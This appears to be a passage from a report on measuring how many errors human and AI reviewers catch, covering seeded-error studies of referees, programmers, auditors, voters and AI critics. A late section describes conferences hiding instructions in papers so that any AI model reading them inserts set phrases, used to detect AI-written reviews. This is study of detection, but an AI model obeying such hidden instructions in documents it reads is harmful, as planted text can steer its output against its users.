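Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors if both rely on the same AI system. Suppose a report has 40 errors, and an AI assistant points out the same 15 to both reviewers, who accept them all. Each then reads the report and finds 5 of the remaining 25, with 1 in common. Each reviewer has found 20 errors, and 16 of them are the same, so the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25. Together they have found 24 different errors, so only one seems to be left, when 16 are. If they had each found 20 errors independently, they would have had about 10 in common, and the estimate would have been about 40.

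The assistant makes 15 errors easy for both reviewers, which creates the same statistical problem as a mix of easy and hard errors. The problem may be worse when the same model also wrote the draft. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ghanem argues that a model tends to overlook the kinds of mistake it makes, since whatever led it to make a mistake also makes the mistake look normal. Using an assistant from another company may not solve this, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Ghanem cites two experiments from 2026 in which programs written by different AI models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. In one, a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

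Those experiments tested AI models as authors of programs, so they are only indirect evidence about people reviewing letters or memos. Ghanem proposes a way to measure the effect directly, the *coincident-failure ratio*:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently seeded errors that the reviewer misses

A ratio of 1 means the reviewer is as good at catching the AI's errors as errors from other sources. A higher ratio means the AI and the reviewer tend to fail in the same places, and a lower one means the reviewer is especially good at catching what the AI gets wrong. Suppose an AI makes an error in 10% of drafts and a reviewer misses 20% of seeded errors. If their failures were independent, 2% of drafts would go out with an error. If 5% do, the reviewer is missing 50% of the AI's errors rather than 20%, and the ratio is 2.5.

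To calculate the ratio, the tester needs drafts in which somebody has already found the AI's errors by careful checking. The seeded errors must come from a source other than that AI, since errors it wrote could share its blind spots.

A high ratio does not prove that the reviewer and the AI share a weakness, because the seeded errors may have been easier for anyone to see. In the hardware-code test described earlier, the ratio for the AI reviewers was about 3, which could have either cause. To find out which, the tester could give the same errors to people who work without AI. If their ratio is also about 3, the seeded errors are too easy. If it is close to 1, the AI reviewers more likely share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

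The coincident-failure ratio also affects estimates based on seeding. In the report where the reviewer caught 60% of the seeded errors and 30 original ones, the miss rate for seeded errors was 40%. If the ratio is 1.5, the reviewer misses 60% of the AI's errors and catches 40%. The estimated number of original errors then rises from 50 to 75, and the number remaining from 20 to 45.

In Ghanem's view, independence depends on how people work, since a reviewer who reads the AI's check first is no longer independent of it. The simplest precaution is for each reviewer to list their own comments before opening the AI's check. The tester can then calculate the overlap from those lists and use whatever the AI adds to correct the document.

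## What reviewers caught in manuscripts, code and accounts

An office whose approvers catch 40% of seeded errors needs other results to compare that figure with. In published studies, referees of medical papers typically caught a quarter to a third of the serious errors, auditors seldom caught more than half, and students checking spreadsheets caught between half and two-thirds. These groups faced very different errors, so the conditions of each study matter more than how the groups rank.

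### Manuscripts with serious errors

The editors of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* tested their referees with a fictitious paper they had written about a trial of propranolol, a heart drug, as a treatment for migraine. It contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues, 1998) reports that the 203 referees who returned reviews caught about 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. Most worryingly, 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, a problem they could have found just by comparing two parts of the paper.

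Referees who caught more errors also gave harsher verdicts. Those who recommended rejection had caught 39% of the major errors, compared with 30% for those who asked for a revision and 17% for the 15 who wanted to accept the paper. Finding errors probably led some referees to reject the paper, but others may have decided to reject it first and then listed more reasons.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) ran the BMJ experiment in which Greenhalgh was an unwitting referee. They sent a paper with eight planted weaknesses to 420 referees and received 221 reports. On average, each report mentioned two of the weaknesses, or 25%. Nobody found more than five and 16% found none, according to HowStuffWorks. If every referee had the same 25% chance of catching each weakness, only about 10% would have found none. The referees therefore seem to have differed in how carefully they read, or in how much they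 chose to write down.

The experiment tested whether hiding authors' names from referees, or requiring referees to sign their reports, changed how many weaknesses they caught. Neither made a clear difference, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses.

The largest set of results comes from the BMJ's training trial. Between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each of its three papers, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Each paper contained nine major errors, and the referees caught an average of 2.58 (29%) in the first, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. They spent nearly two hours on each review on average, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 analysis of trials.

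Weaker referees dropped out along the way, so the rising averages may not be an effect of practice. Referees who went on to a second review had caught an average of 2.67 errors in the first paper, while those who stopped had caught 2.11. Among those who stayed, the average hardly changed between the first paper and the second. The papers also differed, and the errors in the third may have been slightly easier to catch.

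Training had a small effect that did not clearly last. Schroter and colleagues gave one group of referees a full-day workshop and another a package to study at home. On the second paper, two to three months later, trained referees caught about three major errors and untrained ones about two. On the third paper, the averages were 3.4 for the home-study group, 3.2 for the workshop group and 2.7 for the untrained group, and the gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the referees' earlier scores. Of the referees who answered a question after the workshop, 81% had thought their reviews would improve. The 2016 analysis combined this trial with three others of training, mentoring or feedback from editors. It found no improvement in the quality of referees' reports, although the results varied a lot between trials.

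Most of these referees still recommended rejection, despite reporting so few of the errors. Catching any two or three of nine serious flaws is usually enough to stop a document, but when there is only one, the reviewer has to catch that one.

### Subtle errors and favourable impressions

Referees did much worse when the errors were subtle. Kanu Okike, an orthopaedic surgeon, and his colleagues wrote a fictitious paper about communication and safety during operations and put five errors in it. The journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* sent it out as an ordinary submission, and 119 referees reviewed it. They caught fewer than one of the five on average, Okike told Retraction Watch in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016). He cautioned that his team had made the errors subtle so that the paper would still look good, and that referees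 may have been looking for larger problems.

The study mainly tested whether referees judge famous authors more leniently. Half the referees saw the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and 87% of those referees recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who saw no names, according to HealthDay (2016). The referees who saw the names also rated the study's methods higher, although the text was identical.

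The researchers had predicted that famous names would also make referees miss more errors, according to the trial's registration on MedPath. They found no such difference, but the test was weak because referees who catch fewer than one error in five have little room to do worse. A study testing whether a condition harms detection should use errors that reviewers catch about half the time.

An earlier study from the same field did find that a paper's message affects how many errors people catch. Seth Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of Washington, and his team wrote two versions of a fictitious paper about antibiotics after surgery. In one version a treatment worked better than the alternative, and in the other there was no difference. Both had the same methods section and the same five errors in the same places. Referees who read the no-difference version were at least twice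 as likely to catch at least one error, Science News reported in *Journal bias*. At one of the two journals in the study, 98% of referees recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 71% for the no-difference version.

Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about a similar effect of language. His team gave Scandinavian referees the same paper either in English or in their own language. The referees rated the English version as stronger and missed more of the errors he had seeded in it. They may have missed more errors simply because they were reading a second language, but the higher rating suggests that English also made a good impression.

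In both studies, the planted errors stayed the same but the surrounding text changed the result. Comparing two teams by planting equivalent errors in different documents is therefore risky. If one team reviews a memo with good news and the other a memo with bad news, any difference in their scores may come from the memos.

### Code and spreadsheets

Programmers searching small programs for known errors have often done about as well as referees. In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, Myers (1978) gave 59 experienced professionals a short program with 15 known errors. Some tested it on a computer, and others read through the code in teams of three. They found about five errors on average, a third of the total, whichever method they used. Individual results varied enormously. The most effective method was to have two people test the program separately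 and pool their findings.

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1987) compared reading code with running it, using 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. The professionals found more faults by reading the code systematically than by either of two standard testing methods. One group of students did equally well by reading and by testing the program against its specification, so the advantage of reading may depend on experience.

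Security flaws are harder to catch in one respect, because the program works as users want until somebody attacks it. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the apparently better reviewers may therefore just have been more willing to report anything suspicious, a difference in bias rather than sensitivity, as described earlier.

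In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues separated people who had not looked for a flaw from people who could not recognise it. They asked 146 participants, most of them experienced developers, to review a code change that did not check user input, which could let an attacker send commands to a database. Many participants missed the flaw at first but found it once the researchers warned them about it. Sixty participants (41%) could not find it even after the warning.

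Reviewers who needed the warning missed the vulnerability at first because they were paying attention to other things. In a later experiment by the same researchers, with 150 participants, asking reviewers to focus on security made them more likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist produced no clear further gain. Neither the instruction nor the checklist would help many of the 60, who probably needed to learn how the attack works.

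Reviewing spreadsheets is closer to office work than reviewing program code, because reviewers check figures and formulas. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1997), 113 business students searched for seeded errors and caught about half of them. Those who worked from a printout caught 55%, and those who worked on a screen caught 45%. Comparisons between new results and older studies therefore need to account for whether the reviewers read on paper.

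Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked information-systems students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals caught 63% of the errors and groups caught 83%. If each student had an independent 63% chance of catching each error, groups of three would have caught 95%. The shortfall would be expected if students tended to miss the same hard errors, which is also why capture-recapture estimates are usually too low.

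By the same calculation, three journal referees who each catch 29% of the major errors would together catch roughly 64% if their misses were independent, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones. They would probably leave more than a third of the major errors in the paper.

### Accounts

Auditors record their tests of a company's books in *working papers*, which colleagues check before the firm signs its opinion. A staff auditor usually prepares the papers, a more experienced auditor called a senior reviews them, and a manager reviews them again. Managers spend more than half their time on such reviews, according to Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*. Audit review resembles the approval of AI drafts more closely than peer review does, because the reviewer is responsible for someone else's work.

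Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) observe in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* that auditors in seeded-error experiments rarely catch more than 50% of the errors, even in highly simplified papers.

The errors auditors miss depend on their rank. Ramsay found in 1994 that seniors caught more mechanical errors than managers, while managers caught more conceptual ones. In a later experiment, staff auditors, who rank below seniors, caught more mechanical errors than seniors but fewer conceptual ones. When the researchers combined the results of two reviewers, a staff auditor and a senior together outperformed two people of the same rank. An office that wants a second approver may therefore gain more from someone whose experience differs from the first approver's.

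*An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* (Bamber and Ramsay, 1997) tested the professional literature's earlier advice that each rank should look only for the errors it is good at. According to Gold and colleagues, reviewers who looked for every kind of error had higher detection rates than those who concentrated on one. In a further experiment with 35 managers and 39 seniors from a single firm, the specialised reviewers also took longer and had a higher error rate.

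The opposite happened when programmers concentrated on security. One possible reason for the difference is that narrowing the task saves an audit reviewer little work, since the reviewer has to understand the whole audit test before knowing whether a strange figure is an arithmetic slip or a mistake in method. Because a change in instructions can raise or lower the share of errors caught, two tests with different instructions do not give a fair comparison of the reviewers.

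Knowledge of the subject made a large difference. Gold and colleagues cite *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) as finding that auditors who specialised in a client's industry caught 75% of the errors common in that industry. They also cite the same experiment for rates below 50% in somewhat more realistic conditions. The 75% rate comes from experts looking at familiar mistakes, so it would be a demanding standard for a general manager approving drafts on many subjects.

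*The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality* (Carrasco, 2016) tested master's students in accounting who had an average of about seven weeks of audit experience. They reviewed working papers on a fictitious company's investments. The papers contained five mechanical errors, including a missing signature and an adjustment with the debit and credit reversed, and three conceptual errors, including investments in the wrong category. The 67 students in the analysis caught an average of one error out of eight, or about 12%.

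That figure is more striking because the scoring was lenient. Carrasco counted an error as caught if the student asked for more work on the point, wanted to discuss it with the person who had prepared the papers, or said they would seek advice from a superior. The students did not have to explain what was wrong. They caught about 10% of the mechanical errors, which needed little judgement to spot, and 17% of the conceptual ones.

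Carrasco mainly studied the effect of working near a senior colleague. An assistant playing an audit manager sat in the room with some of the students, who knew that she was acting and would not review their work. Those students caught 1.3 errors on average, compared with 0.8 for students working alone. The improvement was mostly among students who had earlier prepared similar working papers themselves. The experiment was small and every group caught few errors, but it suggests that a test in a supervised room may give a higher rate than the same test taken alone.

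*Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that audit reviewers were overconfident in their judgements about errors, and that seniors were no better calibrated than staff auditors. In the software study mentioned earlier, by contrast, reviewers' estimates of the share of errors they had caught were right on average.

These experiments leave out some of the ways auditors normally find mistakes. Caster and colleagues describe a study of 259 errors that auditors had found in 28 real audits of insurance companies. The auditors found more than 56% of them by questioning the client or comparing the figures with what they expected, and another 28% by recalculating figures and tracing them to documents. A reviewer who has only a folder of papers cannot question the client, so the experiments may understate what a reviewer could catch in practice. They may also overstate it, because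 participants have no competing deadlines.

Gold and colleagues point out that auditors do not always report the errors they do find. They asked more than 190 auditors at German firms how willing they would be to report an error they had discovered after the formal review. Auditors were more willing when their office treated mistakes as a normal part of work than when it looked for someone to blame. They were also more willing to report their own mistakes than a colleague's, mainly in offices with a culture of blame. Both effects appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones.

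If one office catches 50% of its seeded errors and another catches 35%, reviewers in the second may read just as carefully but be less willing to embarrass the person who prepared the work. This is less likely with an AI draft, because there is no human author to embarrass, although the approver may still hesitate to criticise a system their manager chose.

### AI systems as reviewers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as a reviewer would. They then trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, on these examples. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review the same code. It also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with it raised fewer of these false alarms than it did alone.

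That work is now mainly of historical interest because AI code reviewers have improved greatly. In the 2026 test on hardware code described earlier, the twelve models missed few bugs.

AI models had much more trouble finding errors in scientific papers, at least in 2025. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two AI models insert errors into papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Each error had to invalidate one of the paper's central claims, and the researchers filtered out superficial edits, which left 713 altered papers with one error each. They then told five AI models to list the passages most likely to contain an error, in order of likelihood.

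| Model | Error within first 3 guesses | Error within first 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The number of guesses allowed greatly affects these scores. GPT 5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than four points with three guesses and by 19 points with ten. Since each paper had only one planted error, a list of ten passages normally includes at least nine without it. Some of those may contain errors that were already in the paper, but a person would have to check all ten to find out.

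The overall ranking neither confirms nor refutes the suggestion that a model overlooks its own kind of mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the planted errors and came last with ten guesses, but GPT 5 came first despite having written all the others.

The FLAWS scores come from models available in autumn 2025, and the companies have since released more capable ones. Such scores can become outdated quickly. Xi and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from earlier in 2025, but replaced it with Sonnet 4.5 because the older model often failed to find any errors. The 39% is therefore a baseline for measuring later models, but a poor guide to what a current system can find.

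Instructions mattered for AI reviewers too. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with 13 papers, each containing one deliberate error. GPT-4 and similar models did poorly when asked for a general review and better when asked specifically for errors. Human referees usually get the general request, which may partly explain their low detection rates.

### The results side by side

| Study | Who reviewed what | Errors in each item | Share caught | Knew it was a test? |
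|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 referees, a medical paper | 10 major, 13 minor | 34% of major, 23% of minor | No |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 referees, a medical paper | 8 | 25% | Most did |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 referees, three medical papers | 9 major | 29%, 30%, 33% | Yes |
| Okike and colleagues | 119 referees, a surgical paper | 5 subtle | Under 20% | No |
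| Myers | 59 programmers, a short program | 15 | About 33% | Yes |
| Braz and colleagues | 146 participants, a code change | 1 security flaw | 59%, some only after a warning | Yes |
| Panko | Students, a spreadsheet | 8 | 63% alone, 83% in threes | Yes |
| Owhoso and colleagues | Specialist auditors, working papers | Errors common in their industry | 75% | Yes |
| Carrasco | 67 accounting students, working papers | 8 | 12% | Yes |
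| Xi and colleagues | GPT 5, 713 altered papers | 1 | 39% with ten guesses | Told to find errors |

The spreadsheet students only had to find errors, while the medical referees also had to judge whether the research was original, important and clearly written, so the table does not show that the students are better reviewers. The researchers also chose the errors for different purposes. Okike's team wanted errors that would not spoil a good impression of the manuscript, whereas the BMJ papers were so bad that rejection was the only sensible verdict.

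The studies also counted catches differently. Carrasco counted a request for more work as a catch, and Xi and colleagues accepted any of ten passages. Both rates would probably be lower if a catch required a correct explanation. The 59% for the security flaw includes people who found it only after the researchers told them it was there, so the share who would have caught it in an ordinary review is smaller.

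Only about half of the referees whom the BMJ and the surgical journal approached completed a review or agreed to join the study. If those who declined resembled those who later dropped out of the BMJ trial, the published rates are somewhat too high for referees in general. An employer, by contrast, can test everyone who approves drafts, including people who would never volunteer, and may get a lower rate for that reason alone.

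Most of the rows also lack a matching false-alarm rate, so some of the higher scores may come from reviewers who were more inclined to object.

The pilot is still a better benchmark for the library's budget memo than any of the results in these rows, because its readers looked for the same eight errors in the same document.

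## Telling unread approvals from missed errors

An approver who read page 10 of the library's memo and believed the inflated savings may benefit from training. One who signed without reading that far probably needs more time, fewer drafts or a firmer manager. A single missed error isn't enough to tell which happened, but the pattern of catches over many drafts often is, if some errors are plain and others subtle.

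### Plain errors and subtle errors

A *reading check* is a seeded error so plain that anyone who reads the passage will notice it. In the library memo, it could be a paragraph about swimming-pool repairs in the section on opening hours. An AI system that opened the wrong file might produce such a paragraph, so it would not immediately give away the test. The wrong total on page 2 is not plain enough because a reader has to add up the column to notice it. Two of the 20 pilot readers missed it.

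Let *r* be the chance that the approver reads the passage, and *d* the chance that an approver who reads it notices a subtle error. Then:

share of plain errors caught = *r*

share of subtle errors caught = *r* × *d*

If approvers catch 60% of the plain errors and 24% of the subtle ones, *r* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.24 ÷ 0.6, or 0.4. Of every 100 subtle errors, 40 get through because the approver didn't read the passage, and another 36 because the approver read it but missed the error. If approvers read everything, the catch rate for subtle errors would rise from 24% to 40%. Training that doubled *d* instead would raise the catch rate to 48%.

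The value of *d* is easier to judge when compared with the pilot catch rate. If careful readers also caught 40% of these subtle errors, approvers who read a passage are doing as well as can be expected. If careful readers caught 80%, the approvers are reading less closely or know less about the subject.

Approving drafts unread also makes misses cluster in the same drafts. Suppose each draft contains three subtle errors, and the approver leaves 40% of drafts unread and has a 60% chance of overlooking each error in the rest. The approver misses all three errors in the 40% left unread and in another 13% that were read (0.6 × 0.6³), or 53% of drafts in total. If every error had an independent 24% chance of being caught, the approver would miss all three in 44% of drafts (0.76³). A tester would need about 240 drafts to detect that difference reliably, so clustering is of little use as a sign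 of unread approvals in a small study.

Putting one plain and one subtle error on the same page works better than putting them in separate drafts. Suppose approvers catch 30 of 50 plain errors and 12 of 50 subtle ones. Under the model, all 12 subtle errors must be in the 30 drafts where they caught the plain error. If the catches were unrelated, about five of the 12 would be in the other 20 drafts, and the chance of finding none there would be less than 1 in 200. Pairing also narrows the 95% interval for *d* to between 25% and 58%, compared with 23% to 69% for separate drafts. The subtle error should come first, because an approver who finds the plain one may become suspicious or stop reading.

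### When the model fails

The model assumes that everyone who reads a passage notices the plain error. Small departures from this assumption change the estimates only slightly. If 95% of pilot readers notice the error, *r* rises from 0.60 to 0.63 and *d* falls from 0.40 to 0.38.

Skimming is a bigger problem because the model doesn't account for it. Suppose an approver reads 30% of drafts carefully and catches 70% of their subtle errors, skims another 30% and catches 10%, and never opens the rest. If the approver notices every plain error even when skimming, the overall catch rates are again 60% for plain errors and 24% for subtle ones. The model still gives a *d* of 0.4, which matches neither the 70% nor the 10%. With three subtle errors per draft, this approver would miss all three in 63% of drafts, rather than the 53% the model predicts.

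Planting errors at several levels of difficulty also helps to expose skimming. If pilot readers catch 100%, 70% and 40% of the errors at three levels, an approver who reads six in ten drafts with the same care and approves the rest unread will catch 60%, 42% and 24%. A steeper drop, such as 60%, 25% and 5%, suggests that the approver skims or doesn't know the subject.

Some approvers read only the summary. A reading check on page 1 can't show whether they read page 9, so the tester needs checks in several places and a separate *r* for each. If approvers catch 90% of the checks in the summary and 30% of those on page 9, most of them are approving the document without reading page 9.

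A team's *r* can also hide differences between people. If half the approvers read everything and the other half read nothing, the team's *r* is 0.5, although no individual reads half the drafts. A few reading checks are enough to identify someone who hardly reads. An approver who read six drafts in ten would miss five checks in a row only about 1% of the time.

Finally, the model counts people who noticed the error but kept quiet as non-readers. This is a particular problem in studies where readers gain nothing by speaking up.

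### Terms and resolutions nobody should accept

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed the company to share their data with the US National Security Agency. The terms would have taken about 16 minutes to read, but half the students spent 14 seconds or less on them. 93% accepted the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses.

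*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney, with surgery within six months. Of the 500, 417 accepted the terms, and only four mentioned the clause when the researchers asked about their concerns. So at least 79 of the 83 people who refused the terms did not mention the kidney. Counting refusals as catches would have credited them with noticing it.

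The median time on the terms was 32 seconds, which suggests that most participants didn't read them. Some may have seen the clause and taken it for a joke, since they thought they were evaluating a new site and the researchers had told them they could delete their accounts afterwards. The 98% figure doesn't predict how reviewers in an office would behave, because social network users aren't paid to read the terms.

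Legislators are paid to consider what they vote on, but in 1971 the Texas House of Representatives passed a resolution praising Albert DeSalvo for "unconventional techniques involving population control and applied psychology". DeSalvo was serving a life sentence and had said he was the Boston Strangler, a serial killer. According to Time's *The Nation*, Representative Tom Moore Jr. had introduced the resolution to show how thoughtlessly members voted on minor bills, and nobody voted against it. He then withdrew it and explained his purpose.

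Moore's stunt is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The resolution gave DeSalvo's name but not his nickname, so a member could have read every word without recognising him. The fact-checking site Snopes says that such resolutions have no real legal effect and that members pass them as favours to one another. A member who found the wording odd might still have voted yes. A reading check in an office should therefore use something that the approver knows enough to recognise and has a reason to stop.

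### Voters and altered ballots

Experiments with voting machines measured separately whether voters looked at their printed ballots and whether they noticed errors. At some American polling places, voters choose candidates on a screen and the machine prints a ballot, which is the official vote. If someone tampered with the machine, the voter would have to notice that the printed ballot was wrong.

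In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They modified real voting machines so that every printed ballot differed from the voter's choices in one contest, and 241 people voted on them. An observer noted who looked at their printed ballot for at least two seconds. Of the 91 people who received no reminder or other help, 40% looked that long, 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong, and 7.8% correctly identified the change in a survey afterwards.

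Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, ran a similar experiment with 108 people in Houston. Only 25 examined their ballots, but 19 of those noticed at least one change. The overall detection rate of 17.6% understates how well these voters noticed changes when they checked, because it includes the 83 who did not examine their ballots.

| Group | Looked at the ballot | Caught a change | Catches as a share of those who looked |
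|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, no help (91 people) | 40% | 7% | 17% |
| Michigan, told after printing that the paper was the official record (25) | 92% | 16% | 17% |
| Michigan, given a list of candidates and asked after printing whether they had checked (21) | 95% | 86% | 90% |
| Houston, everyone (108) | 23% | 18% | 76% |

In the Michigan figures here, a catch means that a voter told a poll worker about the change. The reminder about the official record more than doubled the share of voters who looked, but the share of lookers who caught the change stayed at 17%. With only 25 people in that group, the identical rates are partly luck. Still, they suggest that a glance shouldn't be counted as reading. An organisation that made approvers scroll to the end of every draft might get the same result.

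Voters with a list of candidates did much better, probably because they could compare the ballot with it. Everyone in Houston had such a list, and some of their ballots had changes in 40% of the contests, which may explain why voters there noticed changes so much more often than unaided voters in Michigan. An approver with the accounts open beside the memo is like a voter with a list.

Instructions had a large effect in Houston, where 44% of people who received written and spoken reminders examined the ballot, compared with 2% of those who received none. In Michigan, a sign above the ballot scanner and a reminder before voting made no clear difference, so the timing of a reminder may matter.

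Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, then tested only whether voters could find errors when asked to look. They told 64 people to check their ballots and mark any errors. Across 1,440 contests, the voters missed three changes and raised one false alarm, an accuracy of 99.8%, but most of those contests were unaltered. If the experimental groups were equal in size, 224 contests were altered, and the voters caught nearly 99% of them. Comparing names with a list is much easier than judging a budget, so even approvers who read carefully will rarely come close to that rate.

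### Approvers who leave the reading to an AI

A person can also pass a draft to an AI system and adopt its comments. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested for this among its referees. Some had agreed to use no AI, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their writing. The organisers hid instructions in each paper for an AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. A person would not normally see these instructions, but a model would read them. The organisers drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000.

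Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the hidden-text test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI. A person checked each flagged review in case the reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden text. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers that flagged reviewers had submitted. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of about 53,000 reviews at 1 in 10,000.

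A flag is therefore strong evidence that the reviewer gave the paper to an AI model and used some of the model's text. It does not show that the reviewer skipped reading the paper, since a reviewer could read it closely and then have an AI model write the report. Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

The test also missed most AI use. A reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the model's answer, and the models did not always follow the hidden text. The test flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the no-AI rule. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the reviewers under that rule admitted using AI in an anonymous survey after the reviewing had finished. The survey left out anyone the test had caught. An AI-text detector classed only about half of a sample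 of reviews of the no-AI papers as human-written, although such detectors often mistake polished human writing for AI text.

Results from reviewers who were allowed some AI use suggest the same thing. Of these reviewers, 91.5% said they had used AI, but the hidden text flagged only 2.9% of their reviews. Much of that use, such as polishing the reviewer's own sentences, would not have triggered the test. Some survey respondents thought the method "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

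NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in papers in 2026, and some referees objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He had found the text by converting papers from PDF to Word. He at first rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the text to win a favourable AI review, and changed his mind only when he found hidden text in a second paper. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and said conferences put too much blame on reviewers.

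The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) says the organisers told referees who reported the hidden text not to penalise the papers. That could not help an author whose referee never contacted the organisers. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. The NeurIPS phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a human referee could easily write. Unless the organisers required a rare combination of phrases, a match would be weaker evidence of AI use than at ICML.

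An office that tried this would have to remove the hidden text before sending out a draft. It would also need to exempt approvers who use screen readers, since the software may read the instruction aloud.

#### When the assistant catches the error

Many approvers may use an AI assistant with their employer's permission. If the assistant flags a seeded error and the approver clicks "accept", the organisation learns that the assistant works, but not whether the approver read the draft. Suppose an assistant catches 90% of plain errors and 36% of subtle ones, and the approver accepts every suggestion unread. The formulas give an *r* of 0.9 and a *d* of 0.4, the same as for a diligent reader, although the true *r* is zero.

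The tester should therefore log what the assistant flagged and leave those errors out when estimating *r* and *d*. A good assistant will catch most plain errors, so few may remain. Alternatively, the software can withhold the assistant's warning about the seeded error while showing its other comments. An approver who reads the passage can then still catch the error, but one who relies on the assistant will miss it. The organisation should not call that carelessness if it has told staff to trust the assistant's check.

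If the organisation only wants to know how many errors get out, it can treat the approver and the assistant as one system. It needs the separate figures when the approver's signature is supposed to mean that a person has checked the draft.

### Reading time and edit logs

Most approval software records how long a draft was open and what the approver changed. These logs cover every draft and require no planted errors, but they are weaker evidence than a reading check.

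A very short viewing time is the most informative result. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a normal range of 175 to 300 words a minute for adults reading non-fiction. At that rate, a 12-page memo of 4,800 words should take 16 to 27 minutes. An approver who had it open for 40 seconds did not read it all on that screen, but may have read it on paper or seen an earlier version, so the tester should ask before drawing conclusions.

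Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study of a real polling place where half the voters did not inspect their printed ballots and the rest looked at them for an average of 3.9 seconds. Those ballots had 18 contests. The careful checkers in the 2022 experiment took an average of 226 seconds over 40 contests, and at that pace 18 contests would take about 100 seconds. Pilot readers can provide a similar benchmark for how long it takes to check an AI draft carefully.

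A long time before approval proves much less, because the approver may have been away. In Michigan, voters who noticed the altered contest took an average of 121 seconds between printing and casting their ballots, compared with 43 seconds for the others, but they may have spent some of the extra time deciding what to do after they noticed. In the NameDrop results, students who refused the terms spent about 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted, but the older adults showed no significant difference.

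Asking people how long they read is even less reliable. The older adults said they spent around 12 or 13 minutes on the terms when joining real social networks, but half of them spent about half a minute or less on NameDrop's terms. At ICML, 84% of the reviewers who used AI said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully, a claim that deserves similar caution.

An edit to a sentence shows that a person or an AI assistant worked on it. If an approver rewrites the sentence next to a wrong figure and leaves the figure alone, they probably read the passage and missed the error. A lack of edits is ambiguous, because a doctor who sends an AI-drafted reply unchanged may have read it and found nothing to correct. People who know that managers look at edit counts can also easily inflate them with trivial changes, such as changing a comma.

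Logs are most useful for interpreting a missed reading check. Suppose the planted error was on page 9. If the software recorded that the page never appeared on the approver's screen, and the approver had no other copy, it was an unread approval. If the page was on the screen for three minutes, the tester should recheck whether the error was as obvious as the pilot suggested.

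## What people caught when they checked AI drafts

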